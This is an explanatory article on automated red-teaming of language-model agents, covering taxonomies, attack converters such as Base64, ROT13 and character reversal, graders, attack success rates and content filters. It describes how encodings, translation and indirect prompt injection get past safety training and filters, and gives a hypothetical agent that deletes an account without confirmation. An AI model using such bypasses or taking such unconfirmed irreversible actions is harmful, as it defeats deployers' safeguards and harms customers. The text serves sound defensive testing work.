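# Attack converters and prohibited-action taxonomies in the red-teaming of language models

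## What an automated red-teaming run does

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults before others do. The term comes from warfare by way of computer security. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the red teaming of language models as generally drawing out undesirable behaviour by interacting with the model, usually in conversation. Many companies now use a language model to answer customers in a chat window, and some give it tools to look up or change records on its own. A model with such tools is an agent. A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in its own product or work, usually without having trained it.

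Software can do much of the work of red-teaming. An automated run starts from a list of things the system must not do, writes requests for them, disguises many of the requests, sends them to the system and counts how often it complies. Use of automated runs is growing from a low level. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) cites a survey by MIT Technology Review Insights that found 54% of businesses evaluated their generative models manually, while 26% had begun to use automated methods or already used them consistently.

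### The parts of a run

A run begins with a taxonomy, a structured list of what the system must not produce or do. For a plain chatbot, the entries are kinds of content, such as hate speech or material about self-harm. For an agent, the deployer also needs a prohibited-action taxonomy, which lists actions the agent must never take, or may take only after disclosure or human approval.

The tool derives test objectives from each entry. A test objective is the forbidden result a test tries to obtain, usually written as a plain request. Some tools come with a ready-made set of objectives. For agents, Microsoft generates new requests from the deployer's taxonomy and descriptions of the tools the agent can use.

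Plain requests often fail because developers train their models to refuse them. So the run passes them through an attack converter, a component that encodes, respells or translates a prompt, or changes its medium, before it reaches the target. One simple converter reverses the order of the characters, so that "Where is my sofa?" becomes "?afos ym si erehW". A model that can read reversed text may answer a request it would refuse in plain text, because its training to refuse may not carry over to reversed text.

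Vendors tend to class converters as attack strategies, a broad term for any method of attack. The term also covers attacks that build up over several turns of conversation, and indirect prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a document, instead of typing them as its user.

The target is the model, application or agent under test, in a stated configuration. The same model can behave differently with different instructions, different tools, or a content filter (a classifier outside the model that blocks or flags inputs or outputs). A result reported without these details is hard to interpret and harder to repeat.

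A grader, which can be a rule, a model or a person, then decides whether the attack succeeded. A crude grader may only search the reply for a telltale phrase. Derczynski and colleagues use keyword rules of this kind alongside trained classifiers, and they call detecting failures a severely challenging open problem. Any grading errors carry over into the final figure.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks, or of test objectives, that the grader counts as successful. The run's report gives this rate overall and by category, usually with the individual exchanges underneath. It does not give coverage, the part of a system's possible failures that the tests could detect. A failure that nobody wrote an objective for cannot raise the rate.

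In a multi-turn attack, the software grades each reply, uses the grade to write its next message, and repeats this until it reaches the objective or runs out of turns.

Each of the main tools uses its own terms for these parts. PyRIT is Microsoft's open-source toolkit, garak is NVIDIA's open-source scanner, and the AI Red Teaming Agent is a service that Microsoft hosts on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications.

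| Part | PyRIT | garak | AI Red Teaming Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Harm categories, written into the datasets | A published scheme that groups the results | Risk categories; for agents, a taxonomy that the user confirms |
| Test objective | Prompt or template in a dataset | Probe, which also holds the attack wording | Seed prompt or attack objective |
| Converter | Prompt converter | Buff | One kind of attack strategy |
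| Target | Target | Generator | Target |
| Grader | Scorer | Detector | Evaluator |
| Report | Saved record of prompts and replies | Run log, log of hits, summary page | Scorecard with the ASR |

The first row does not show when the taxonomy is chosen. A garak user can run the probes first and then choose a taxonomy to sort the results. Derczynski and colleagues warn that different groupings of the same run show failures concentrated in different places. In Microsoft's tests of prohibited actions, the taxonomy comes first and determines which attacks exist.

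### One test, from taxonomy to report

A hypothetical furniture retailer has a customer-service agent on its website. The agent can look up orders, change addresses, issue refunds, delete accounts and send email. The retailer did not train the underlying model but pays its developer for access. The retailer wrote a page of instructions for the agent and connected its tools to the order system.

The retailer sets up a test copy of the agent with fictitious customers and roughly follows the sequence in Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud*. There the user chooses the graders, has the software draft a taxonomy, reviews it, and then starts a run with chosen attack strategies.

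The draft sorts the agent's powers by how much harm a mistake would do. It lists refunds as high-risk and requires staff approval for them. It lists account deletion as irreversible, so the agent must first tell the customer what they will lose and get a clear yes. A manager at the retailer reads the draft and changes the refund rule, because company policy lets the agent refund small sums without approval. Without that change, every small refund would have been reported as a failure. Microsoft (2025) requires a person to confirm the taxonomy so that the tests follow the organisation's own policies.

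The test objective drawn from the entry on account deletion is to get the agent to delete a fictitious customer's account without the warning and confirmation. The software writes this as an ordinary customer message and sends it undisguised. The agent replies that deletion will erase the order history and asks whether the customer is sure, so the grader marks the attack as failed.

The converter then reverses the characters of the same message, and the software sends it again. Suppose this time the agent decodes the text, takes it for an instruction and immediately calls the deletion tool. The grader has to check that call as well as the reply, because an agent can refuse in words after it has already deleted the account, or announce a deletion that never happened. In this case, the grader finds that the agent deleted the account without warning first, and marks the attack as successful.

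The report records this as a single line: irreversible action, account deletion, reversed characters, succeeded. It shows the agent's reply and the tool call beside that line. The attacking message may be missing, because Microsoft redacts harmful or adversarial inputs from the results of cloud runs to spare the people who read them. The retailer's engineers can still act on the result. They might rewrite the agent's instructions or, more dependably, change the order system so that it rejects any deletion without a recorded confirmation. They can't yet estimate how often the failure happens, because the attack succeeded in a single attempt and the same message might not work again.

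### How it differs from other tests

The main advantage of automated red-teaming over manual work is speed. When Microsoft released PyRIT, it described an exercise on one of its Copilot assistants in which the team picked a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and graded all the replies in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft also said in the announcement that the toolkit is "not a replacement" for manual work, which is often needed to find blind spots.

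In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) give reasons for keeping people involved. They belong to Microsoft's red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. They find that language models grade simple matters well enough, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where the team has had to bring in specialists. People also invent attacks that are not on any existing list. In one operation, the team first identified an application's internal functions, then used an indirect prompt injection to produce a script that ran them, and finally extracted private user data. The team wrote the injections by hand, and each step depended on what they had learned from the previous one.

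A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a common scoring method, so that anyone can compare models. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking because a benchmark measures notions of harm that already exist, whereas a red team can discover new ones and probe the particular setting in which a system works. This is a fair description of their own operations, but it fits an automated run less well. A tool that sends its stock objectives through its stock converters and returns a percentage is doing something very close to benchmarking. The run becomes more like red teaming as its objectives come to depend on the system under test, as they do in the retailer's deletion test. However, if the software writes new attacks for each run, two runs a month apart are no longer quite the same test.

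The third relative is the penetration test, in which security specialists try to break into a computer system with the owner's permission. The designers of garak openly borrowed from this tradition, modelling the tool's mechanics on Nmap, a program that sends packets to the machines on a network and analyses the responses. But a conventional security flaw is usually reproducible, and its severity is straightforward to judge. A language model can answer the same message differently on two occasions, and whether an answer is harmful may depend on a policy that someone still has to write. A red team also looks for a wider range of faults, including offensive or misleading output as well as break-ins.

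Neither test replaces the other. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined a video-processing application built on generative AI and found that an outdated media component let an attacker upload a crafted file and potentially reach internal resources. Rewording prompts would not have exposed this flaw. The retailer also needs ordinary security testing of its order system.

### Why test a model that its developer has tested

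The developer of the retailer's model has presumably red-teamed it already, and for some risks a second round partly repeats that work. But the developer tested a model, and the retailer is deploying a system that did not exist at the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model might be used as a creative-writing assistant or to summarise patient records, and that the stakes are far higher in the second use. They add that attacks that work on a bare model may fail on a finished product, and that attacking the model alone misses weaknesses in the rest of the system. The retailer's result could therefore be better or worse than the developer's.

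The developer also cannot tell which refunds need a manager's approval, because the retailer decided that. Derczynski and colleagues draw on earlier work to argue that an attack can only take place where there is some explicit knowledge of what the application's builder intended. On that view, no one else can do part of the retailer's testing until the retailer has written down its policy.

Developers update models that are already in service, and deployers swap one model for another. Microsoft therefore recommends runs when a team chooses a model, when it upgrades or fine-tunes one, before release, and on a schedule after release.

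### Where the tools came from and who owns them

Microsoft released Counterfit, an automation framework for older kinds of machine learning, in 2021, but found that it did not suit generative systems. PyRIT (the Python Risk Identification Tool) began in 2022 as one-off scripts for the company's red team, and Microsoft published it in February 2024. The announcement acknowledged that garak already existed. The paper describing garak followed in June 2024, from authors at NVIDIA, two universities and the company vijil. They meant garak partly for security teams with little AI experience, who until then had to rely on whatever code researchers published with their papers.

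Both are programs that a user installs and runs. In April 2025 Microsoft built PyRIT into a hosted service, the AI Red Teaming Agent, and added its own attacking model, along with graders and a scorecard. The launch version tested for content safety failures. In November 2025 Microsoft extended the service to agents, with tests for prohibited actions, leaks of sensitive data, departures from the assigned task, and indirect prompt injection. Both releases were public previews, which Microsoft offers without a service-level agreement and advises against using in production.

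Promptfoo, the other widely used tool, came from a start-up that Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded in 2024 to help developers test their applications. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to acquire the company and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running agents in businesses. The deal was still subject to closing conditions at the time, but according to the project's repository, Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI and remains open source under the permissive MIT licence. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promised that the tool would keep supporting models from a range of providers.

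All of these tools were current in 2026. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison updated on 9 November, lists October releases of both Promptfoo and garak. According to NVIDIA's *garak* site, the company and a community of volunteers maintain the scanner. The index lists version 1.1.0 of PyRIT, released in September, but the package page, Microsoft's *PyRIT*, lists the newer version 1.2.1. Old links to PyRIT lead to a notice that the code has moved to Microsoft's main GitHub account. PyRIT can test complete applications over the web, but the hosted service built on it is more limited. Microsoft's instructions for cloud runs, as of May 2026, restrict targets to models and agents on the company's own platforms, so the retailer could use the service only if its agent ran on one of those platforms.

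## Attack converters and what they can reveal

An attack converter is a function that takes a prompt P and returns a prompt P′, which is meant to make the same request in a different form. If the target keeps refusing P but complies with P′, its refusal depended on the form of the request. This conclusion holds only if P′ does make the same request and the target can read it.

Microsoft's *Converters*, the guide to this part of PyRIT, defines a converter more loosely, as anything that transforms a prompt before it reaches the target. In its paper on the toolkit, Microsoft lists the aims as changing the medium, varying the inputs and raising the attack success rate. A converter can do all of that without preserving the request, so PyRIT's list includes some that append text to a request or write a new one. A success with one of those is weak evidence about the effect of a request's form.

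### The families in PyRIT

The guide listed 82 converters in May 2026, of which 63 turn text into other text.

Encodings rewrite a text in another notation by a fixed rule. ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "What time do you open on Sunday?" becomes "Jung gvzr qb lbh bcra ba Fhaqnl?" Base64, often used to transmit data, represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols. PyRIT also has converters for Morse code, Braille and binary.

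Converters that change individual characters usually leave the text legible to a person. One puts dashes between the letters, which gives "W-h-a-t t-i-m-e d-o y-o-u o-p-e-n o-n S-u-n-d-a-y-?" Others swap letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, or insert zero-width characters, which are invisible on screen.

Converters that reword or translate a prompt usually require a second language model, which might paraphrase the request, change its tone or tense, or put it into French. This model can produce different text each time, so PyRIT stores the original prompt alongside the converted one for later inspection.

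Other converters change the medium, turning text into speech, an image or a QR code. Microsoft's *File Converters* covers PDF and Word documents. Others alter existing recordings and pictures by adding noise or an echo, or by compressing or rotating them. Microsoft describes one that shifts a recording's frequency, by default above the range of human hearing.

A tester can also convert only part of a prompt. Microsoft's *Selectively Converting* explains how to mark the words to change or select them by pattern or position. With only the last word in Base64, the question about opening hours becomes "What time do you open on U3VuZGF5?" The rest stays readable, so the tester can find out whether the target was reacting to that one word.

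Finally, a tester can stack converters so that each works on the output of the one before. The order matters. In Microsoft's example, a model first rewords "tell me how to cut down a tree" as a question about the steps to fell a tree, and a second converter adds the dashes. In the opposite order, the model would have to reword a string of dashed letters. The 63 text converters alone allow 3,906 ordered pairs, so in any real run a tester tries a small selection.

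PyRIT can also convert the model's replies. If the tester translated a prompt into French, a response converter can translate the answer back into English for the grader. This adds another possible source of error, since a bad translation could make a refusal look like help.

### What is not a converter

Microsoft lists 24 attack strategies in a single table for its hosted service. Three of them work differently from the rest. "Multi turn" and "Crescendo" are conversations, and "Indirect Jailbreak" is indirect prompt injection.

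A converter can finish its work before the target responds, but no one can write a whole multi-turn attack in advance. Indirect prompt injection changes the route a text takes to the target. A customer of the furniture retailer who puts a request in a Word file and uploads it to the chat has changed the medium. It becomes an indirect injection if a stranger emails the same file to the shop and the agent reads it while sorting the post.

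Microsoft's RAMPART package, which reuses PyRIT's Word converter, separates changing the form of a text from delivering it. Its *API Reference* describes converters as transforming a text "before injection or delivery". A tester can also combine the two strategies by converting every message in a long conversation or the text hidden in an email.

The distinction matters when engineers have to fix the fault. If reversed text gets past the retailer's agent, they could decode unusual text before the agent sees it. If the agent obeys an instruction in an email, they have to stop it from following strangers' instructions, which may be written in plain English.

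### Why the form of a request can matter

Safety training probably covers fewer forms of input than a model can read. *Jailbroken* (2023) calls this mismatched generalisation. Developers first train a model on huge and varied text, and later on a much smaller set of examples that teach it what to refuse. Large models pick up Base64 in the first stage and learn to follow instructions written in it. If the refusal examples are all in ordinary prose, the model may not refuse the same requests in Base64. The paper offers this as a plausible explanation for how GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 behaved.

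*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the idea and adds the hypothesis that transformations a model resists individually may succeed in combination. If that is right, testing each converter alone will miss some failures. The paper also revisits a separate weakness, in which a prompt creates a conflict between a model's training to be helpful and its training to be safe, for instance by claiming an educational purpose. PyRIT's persuasion converter may exploit this weakness as well as any gap in the forms of prompt that safety training covered, so it is harder to attribute its successes to form.

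If attacks work because their form is unfamiliar, restoring a familiar form should help. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) proposes a safeguard based on this idea, in effect a converter in reverse. A model rewrites each incoming prompt in plain English, and the target answers the rewritten version. A safe answer to that version is also a safe answer to the original, provided the rewriting keeps the meaning. The paper recommends a rewriting model at least as capable as the target, since a weaker one might not understand prompts that the target can.

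The other proposed explanation is that a content filter may read a text differently from the model behind it. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two open filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, each in 19 transformed versions. Neither filter blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful requests in any true cipher. But when the requests were in full-width letters, the broad Latin characters used in East Asian typesetting, Llama Guard blocked 85 and WildGuard blocked none.

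A request can get past a filter because the filter could not decode it, or because the filter decoded it and still let it through. More training on verdicts can help only in the second case. To tell the two apart, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to separate harmful from harmless requests in plain text. They then applied it unchanged to encoded versions of the requests. In one Caesar cipher, which shifts letters along the alphabet, the probe classified 77 of 100 harmful requests as harmful, while Llama Guard blocked none of them. The probe had probably picked up surface features of the text, because the model underlying Llama Guard could not decode that cipher at all.

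After stricter controls, only one transformation, zero-width characters, still produced firm evidence that a filter had recognised harmful content and passed it anyway. This evidence appeared in 8 requests in 100 for Llama Guard and 7 in 100 for WildGuard. Zhang and colleagues leave open why the ciphers got past the filters. The filters may have been unable to read them, but the experiment does not establish this.

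### Ordinary speakers and altered requests

Translation is a converter for a tester who starts with an English prompt, but a Somali speaker may simply be writing in their own language. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compares how often four open-weight models refused 100 prompts in English and in Somali. Llama-3.1-8B refused every English prompt and 7% of the Somali ones. Gemma-2-9B, the most consistent of the four, refused every English prompt and 60% of the Somali ones. Refusal rates do not show how many of the Somali answers would have been useful, but the results fit the idea of mismatched generalisation and did not require a sophisticated attack.

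The repair also has to be different. A furniture shop could reject Base64 in its chat window and inconvenience almost nobody, but it can't reject Somali without turning away customers who write in it. The same problem applies to rejecting several other items in PyRIT's list, such as speech and Arabizi, which is Arabic typed in Latin letters and digits.

Bilingual people sometimes mix languages, and testers can imitate this by translating only part of a prompt. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) does so with 190 harmful behaviours. With the same part translated, Mistral Small 4 complied unsafely in 22.6% of cases, DeepSeek in 10.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.6% and GPT-5.4-mini in 0.5%. A deployer therefore can't assume that one model's result on mixed-language prompts will hold for another.

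Other converters change or obscure the request itself. Microsoft notes that adding diacritical marks can change a text's meaning. The tense converter puts a request into the past, so the question about opening hours becomes "What time did you open on Sunday?" An agent that replies with last week's hours has not answered the original question. The problem is worse when the test objective is an action, because "Delete my account" might become "I deleted my account", which contains no request, and the agent would pass the test by doing nothing. One PyRIT converter keeps only the first letter of each word, leaving "W t d y o o S", from which nobody could reliably recover the question.

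Anyone reading the results should therefore compare a sample of the converted prompts with the originals. PyRIT stores both and has a converter that lets a person review prompts before they are sent. The count should exclude any prompt that no longer conveys the test objective, whether or not the target refused it.

### Targets that cannot read the text

A model that cannot decode ROT13 will not carry out a forbidden request written in it. It will reply that it doesn't understand, or misread the request and answer a different question. Many graders will record either reply as a failed attack, so the model will look safe even though it didn't refuse.

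Small models often cannot decode transformed requests. The models underlying Zhang and colleagues' two filters could not decode 12 and 14 of the 19 transformations, respectively. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) leaves out its ROT13 results because none of the tested models could decode the cipher. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) note that a low rate of compliance with encoded requests in their own tests cannot establish that the models refused.

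The measured rate of unsafe answers can also depend heavily on how missing answers are handled. On one set of plain requests, the small reasoning model VibeThinker-3B produced a final answer only 63.8% of the time, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting every missing answer as safe would have lowered the rate to 11.7% without any change in the model's behaviour.

A tester can guard against this by sending a harmless question through the same converter. The retailer might use reversed text to ask for its opening hours, and then to ask for an account to be deleted. Comparing the two replies gives a much better idea of what happened.

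| Harmless question, converted | Forbidden request, converted | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Refusal | The target can read this form and its refusal carries over |
| Correct answer | Compliance | The form gets past the target's safeguards |
| Confused answer | Confused answer | No evidence about safety in this form |
| Refusal or block | Refusal or block | The system rejects the form itself, whatever the request |

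The last row can conceal a problem for ordinary users, whose harmless requests may also be blocked. Many encoded test prompts include a wrapper, a sentence or two stating that the text is in code. For one transformation, Zhang and colleagues found that WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain-text requests inside the wrapper, but only 25 of 100 harmful requests that were actually encoded. Without the harmless requests, those 25 blocks would have looked like a modest success.

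The wrapper can also determine whether the target decodes a prompt. PyRIT's converter for Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet, has an option to add a description of the cipher and an example, which is off by default. Two runs labelled "Atbash" may therefore be different tests, so a report should give the converter's settings as well as its name.

### Whether the answer is any use

A target can also decode a request, agree to it, and then give a worthless answer. Graders that only check whether the target refused would count that as a successful attack. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) finds that most earlier automated graders put too much weight on the target's willingness to answer and ignored its ability to do so well. The paper's own grader considers both and gives lower scores. The paper reports that unusual encodings, in particular, often appear to make the target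 less capable.

To test that suspicion, an experimenter has to rule out refusal as a cause of worse answers. StrongREJECT describes two ways to do this. The experimenter can send converted forbidden prompts to a model with no safety training, which will answer anything, or send converted harmless prompts to an ordinary model. In either case, any drop in the quality of the answers comes from the conversion.

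*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures the loss. Its experiments first make a model refuse questions that have checkable answers, such as school mathematics, and then attack it. Let B be the share of questions the model answered correctly before it learned to refuse, and J the share it answers correctly when an attack succeeds. The jailbreak tax is (B − J) / B, the fraction of the original accuracy lost. If a model used to answer 80% correctly and answers 60% correctly under a successful attack, the tax is 25%. The calculation excludes attacks that the model refused, so an attack that often fails isn't confused with one that makes the answers less accurate.

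Jailbreaks reduce models' capabilities less as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) applied 28 attacks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. To avoid understating what an attacker could get, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best. In audited transcripts from three of the models, success at decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.793), and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

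The loss also depended on the task. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40%. That figure comes from a subset of the attacks and is the least certain, but the task is the closest to the retailer's situation.

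Older findings that converted attacks produce poor answers therefore offer little reassurance about new models. If a target attempts a prohibited request and fails, its refusal still did not carry over to the converted prompt, and a more capable successor with the same gap might succeed. It makes sense for testers to record separately whether the target attempted the request and whether the result was useful.

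For agents, "useful" needs a careful definition. Suppose the retailer's agent misreads a reversed message and deletes the wrong customer's account. The attacker did not get what they wanted, but the retailer still lost an account. A grader that checks only for the named account would mark the attack as failed.

### Results on recent models

Recent results for individual converters are patchy. The most detailed results are on leaks of the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026), attacks using Base64 and Morse code extracted the instructions in only 4% to 9% of attempts on GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks using some common configuration-file formats succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on GPT-4.1-mini and more than 60% on Gemini. The paper attributes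 the leaks mainly to a change in how the model interprets the task.

When the experimenters rewrote the instructions to resist such requests, Base64's success rate fell to 0% on GPT-4.1-mini and about 2% on Gemini. The two most successful file formats still worked 41% and 63% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini. The rates are multiples of 1/46, so each is probably based on 46 attempts, and small differences between converters mean little. But the gap between Base64 and the file formats is too large to be chance, and a test suite made up of exotic-looking ciphers would have missed the file formats.

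For harmful content, *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) reports success rates of at most 3.1% for fixed-rule encodings on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with up to 57.2% for rewritings by another language model. Small open models do far worse. Latif and colleagues tested 17 model configurations using *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests that also comes in 20 altered versions, including encodings and translations. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those in the altered version that worked best against it. The 91.5% figure is the worst of 20 results, selected after testing, so it does not predict how often the model would fail in deployment.

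None of these studies compares converters one by one on a current flagship model while also checking that the model can decode each one. Zhu and colleagues come closest, with results for individual attacks on Opus 4.6, but they measured accuracy on science questions rather than refusal. There is not yet a sound basis for ranking PyRIT's converters by how much they reveal about the strongest models.

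### Are simple encodings obsolete?

A deployer could reasonably doubt that Base64 still deserves part of a test budget, since the trick has been public since at least 2023 and developers have had time to train against it. In a comparison of PyRIT converters, *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) reports that the unconverted prompt did best and that even models with 8 billion parameters now appear to detect Base64 reliably.

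"Detect" may overstate what models of that size can do. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* dropped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from its Base64 test because the model could not decode the text. The two larger models in that test, Qwen2.5-14B and 32B, could decode it. The paper fairly calls the attack's effectiveness on them limited, though about a fifth of their replies scored above 0.3 on StrongREJECT's scale of harmfulness.

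The objection is right that a tester looking for new weaknesses in a well-defended model will learn more from rewording, translation and attacks tailored to the application than from another fixed cipher. A low attack success rate with Base64 is also poor evidence that the model resists other attacks.

Simple encodings are still useful for regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change to check that nothing has broken. A fixed rule always converts the same prompt in the same way, takes very little compute and needs no second model. If the retailer's agent refused a Base64 request in ten attempts out of ten last month and complies with the same request in four out of ten today, the system must have changed. Converters that rely on a language model can produce different output each time, but a tester can save that output and send the same text again.

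Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode off and on, using identical weights and plain requests. At one size, the share of unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. At the largest size, the rise was under two percentage points and could have been chance. A deployer could not know in advance which case applied to its own model. They also tested the OLMo 3 models at successive stages of training and found that later stages were not always safer.

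A handful of fixed encodings is enough for this purpose. The tester should report them separately from the other attacks, since a large block of easy passes lowers the overall success rate. The tester should also repeat each encoding's harmless control question at every model upgrade, because the new model may be able to read an encoding that the old one could not.

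## Content filters as part of the system under test

A regression test can give a new result when the content filter around a model changes, even if the model itself has not. Deployers can adjust a filter without retraining the model, and many have a filter they did not choose. Microsoft applies filters to every model it sells through Foundry, apart from audio models such as Whisper, so a team testing a model there is usually testing a filter as well.

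### How a filter reaches a verdict

Azure AI Content Safety, the Microsoft service behind those filters, detects four categories of harmful content: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In each category, a classifier rates the text as safe, low, medium or high in severity. The deployer sets a threshold, and the filter blocks anything at or above it. The default threshold is medium for all four categories, in both prompts and replies. Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid." as an example of low-severity hate, which the default settings would let through.

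Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock Guardrails, has six categories, which AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists as hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct and prompt attack. The bigger difference is that Bedrock's filter acts on how confident the classifier is that the content is harmful, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, whereas Azure's acts on how severe the content is. The angry customer's message is mild but unmistakably an insult, so Azure's default lets it through, while Bedrock might block it even at its weakest active setting.

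The setting names are also reversed, so a threshold of "Low" blocks the most on Azure but a strength of "Low" blocks the least on Bedrock. Microsoft describes Low as flagging everything of low severity and higher, but labels it the least restrictive setting. Companies that resell the service can choose their own defaults. MuleSoft, whose gateway software calls the Azure service, offers thresholds of 0, 2, 4 and 6, with 2 as the default. If those numbers correspond in order to Microsoft's four levels, MuleSoft's default blocks low-severity content that Microsoft's default allows.

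Both providers use a separate detector for attempts to manipulate the model. Microsoft's version, Prompt Shields, returns a yes or no instead of a severity level. One part checks what users type, and another checks documents for hidden instructions. Microsoft's list of attack types includes encodings and ciphers, so the detector targets some of the same transformations that converters apply. Microsoft gives the example of a user who asks to talk only in URL encoding, a request that contains nothing harmful. A detector trained on such examples may block converted prompts for their form alone, including the harmless control question.

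The four content categories do not help with the retailer's deletion test. "Please delete my account" is not hateful, sexual or violent, and a good classifier should rate it as safe. Microsoft's Task Adherence control, which is in preview, looks for tool calls that do not fit the user's instructions, but the customer did ask for the deletion.

A filter's accuracy can also depend on the language. Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers for its four categories on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and warns that accuracy may vary in others. The Somali speaker from the previous section may therefore have a less accurate filter as well as a model that refuses less often.

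### Where filters sit

An input filter checks a prompt before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. Agents need more checkpoints because they also exchange data with tools. If a customer asks a retailer's agent about a late sofa, Azure can scan the customer's message, the agent's request to the order system, the record that comes back, and the final answer. The two checks on tools are still in preview. Microsoft estimates that each checkpoint adds 50 to 100 milliseconds, so all four would add 200 to 400 milliseconds.

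A filter may check only part of the model's input. In Azure's chat interface, the filter checks the latest user message for the four harm categories, while the model receives the whole conversation. To have Azure check an email or web page for hidden instructions, the developer has to mark where the document begins and ends. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that Bedrock also requires developers to tag the user's part of the input for two of the ways of calling a model. Without those tags, the filter catches no prompt attacks, even though the deployer has configured it.

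The filter settings for an agent can also differ from those for its model. Microsoft calls a named set of filter settings a guardrail. An agent inherits its model's guardrail unless an engineer assigns it one of its own, which replaces the model's completely. If the new guardrail has no violence check on tool calls, nothing scans them for violence, however strict the model's settings were. A developer can also specify a different guardrail for a single request to a model. The retailer's test software therefore has to send requests with the same settings as the live website, or it will be testing a different system.

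### Filter and model together

Suppose the retailer tests its system with a set of forbidden requests, first in plain text and then converted. Let m be the share of requests the filter misses, and c the share of those that the model complies with. The attack success rate of the whole system is m × c. The figures below are invented.

| Form of request | Filter misses (m) | Model complies with those (c) | Attack succeeds (m × c) |
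|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Converted | 60% | 5% | 3% |

Out of 1,000 plain requests, 50 reach the model and 5 succeed. Out of 1,000 converted requests, 600 reach the model and 30 succeed, so the system fails six times as often. Of the requests that reach it, the model complies with converted ones half as often as plain ones, perhaps because it cannot decode some of them. Anyone who saw only the model's results would conclude that conversion makes the attacks weaker. The filter's results alone would overstate the effect of conversion, because its miss rate is twelve times as high for converted requests.

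A report that gives one percentage has to state whether that figure describes the model, the filter or both. *SelfGrader* (2026), which proposes a new filter, gives the measures separate names. Its "pass guardrail rate" is the share of attacks that get past the filter, and its "attack success rate" is the share that get past both the filter and the model.

Testers need to run the same requests through both the filter and the model and match up the results. Testing the two separately and multiplying their failure rates works only if the failures are unrelated. Suppose two teams had produced the percentages in the table separately, with each sending every request straight to its own component. The filter might block all of the 5% of converted requests that the model complied with, in which case no attack would succeed, or miss all of them, in which case 5% would. The possible range for plain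 requests is also 0% to 5%, so the teams could not tell which form of request was more dangerous.

### A test with filters on and off

A fuller test varies whether the filters are on, whether the tester converts the request, and whether the request is forbidden or ordinary. Testers use ordinary requests to measure wrongful blocking, and the deployer has to supply them because automated attack tools leave them out. Microsoft lists this omission among the known limitations of its red-teaming service.

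| Request | Filters off | Filters on |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, plain | How often the model complies by itself | How often the whole system fails |
| Forbidden, converted | Whether conversion weakens the model's refusals | Whether conversion gets past the whole system |
| Ordinary, plain | How often the model refuses a harmless request | How often the system turns away a customer for no reason |
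| Ordinary, converted | Whether the model can read this form | Whether the system rejects the form itself |

The tester should use the same converted text in both columns and repeat each request several times. The ordinary requests should include some that look alarming out of context, such as a customer asking the retailer how to kill woodworm in an oak table.

On Azure, only customers Microsoft has approved can turn off the filters for the models it sells directly. Azure and Bedrock both have a setting that records what a filter detects without blocking it. Where this setting is available, a single run gives both the filter's verdict and the model's answer to the same request, so chance variation between runs does not affect the comparison. Azure does not offer the setting for agents. It would also be less informative for them, because a block partway through a task changes what the agent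 does next.

The test software also has to recognise a block. Azure may return an error code instead of a reply, or a reply that stops with the reason "content_filter". Software written to discard errors would discard blocked requests too. In the invented example, it would drop 400 of the 1,000 converted requests and report 30 successful attacks out of 600. That 5% is the model's rate on requests that passed the filter, while the whole system's rate is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%.

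### Two evaluations of real filters

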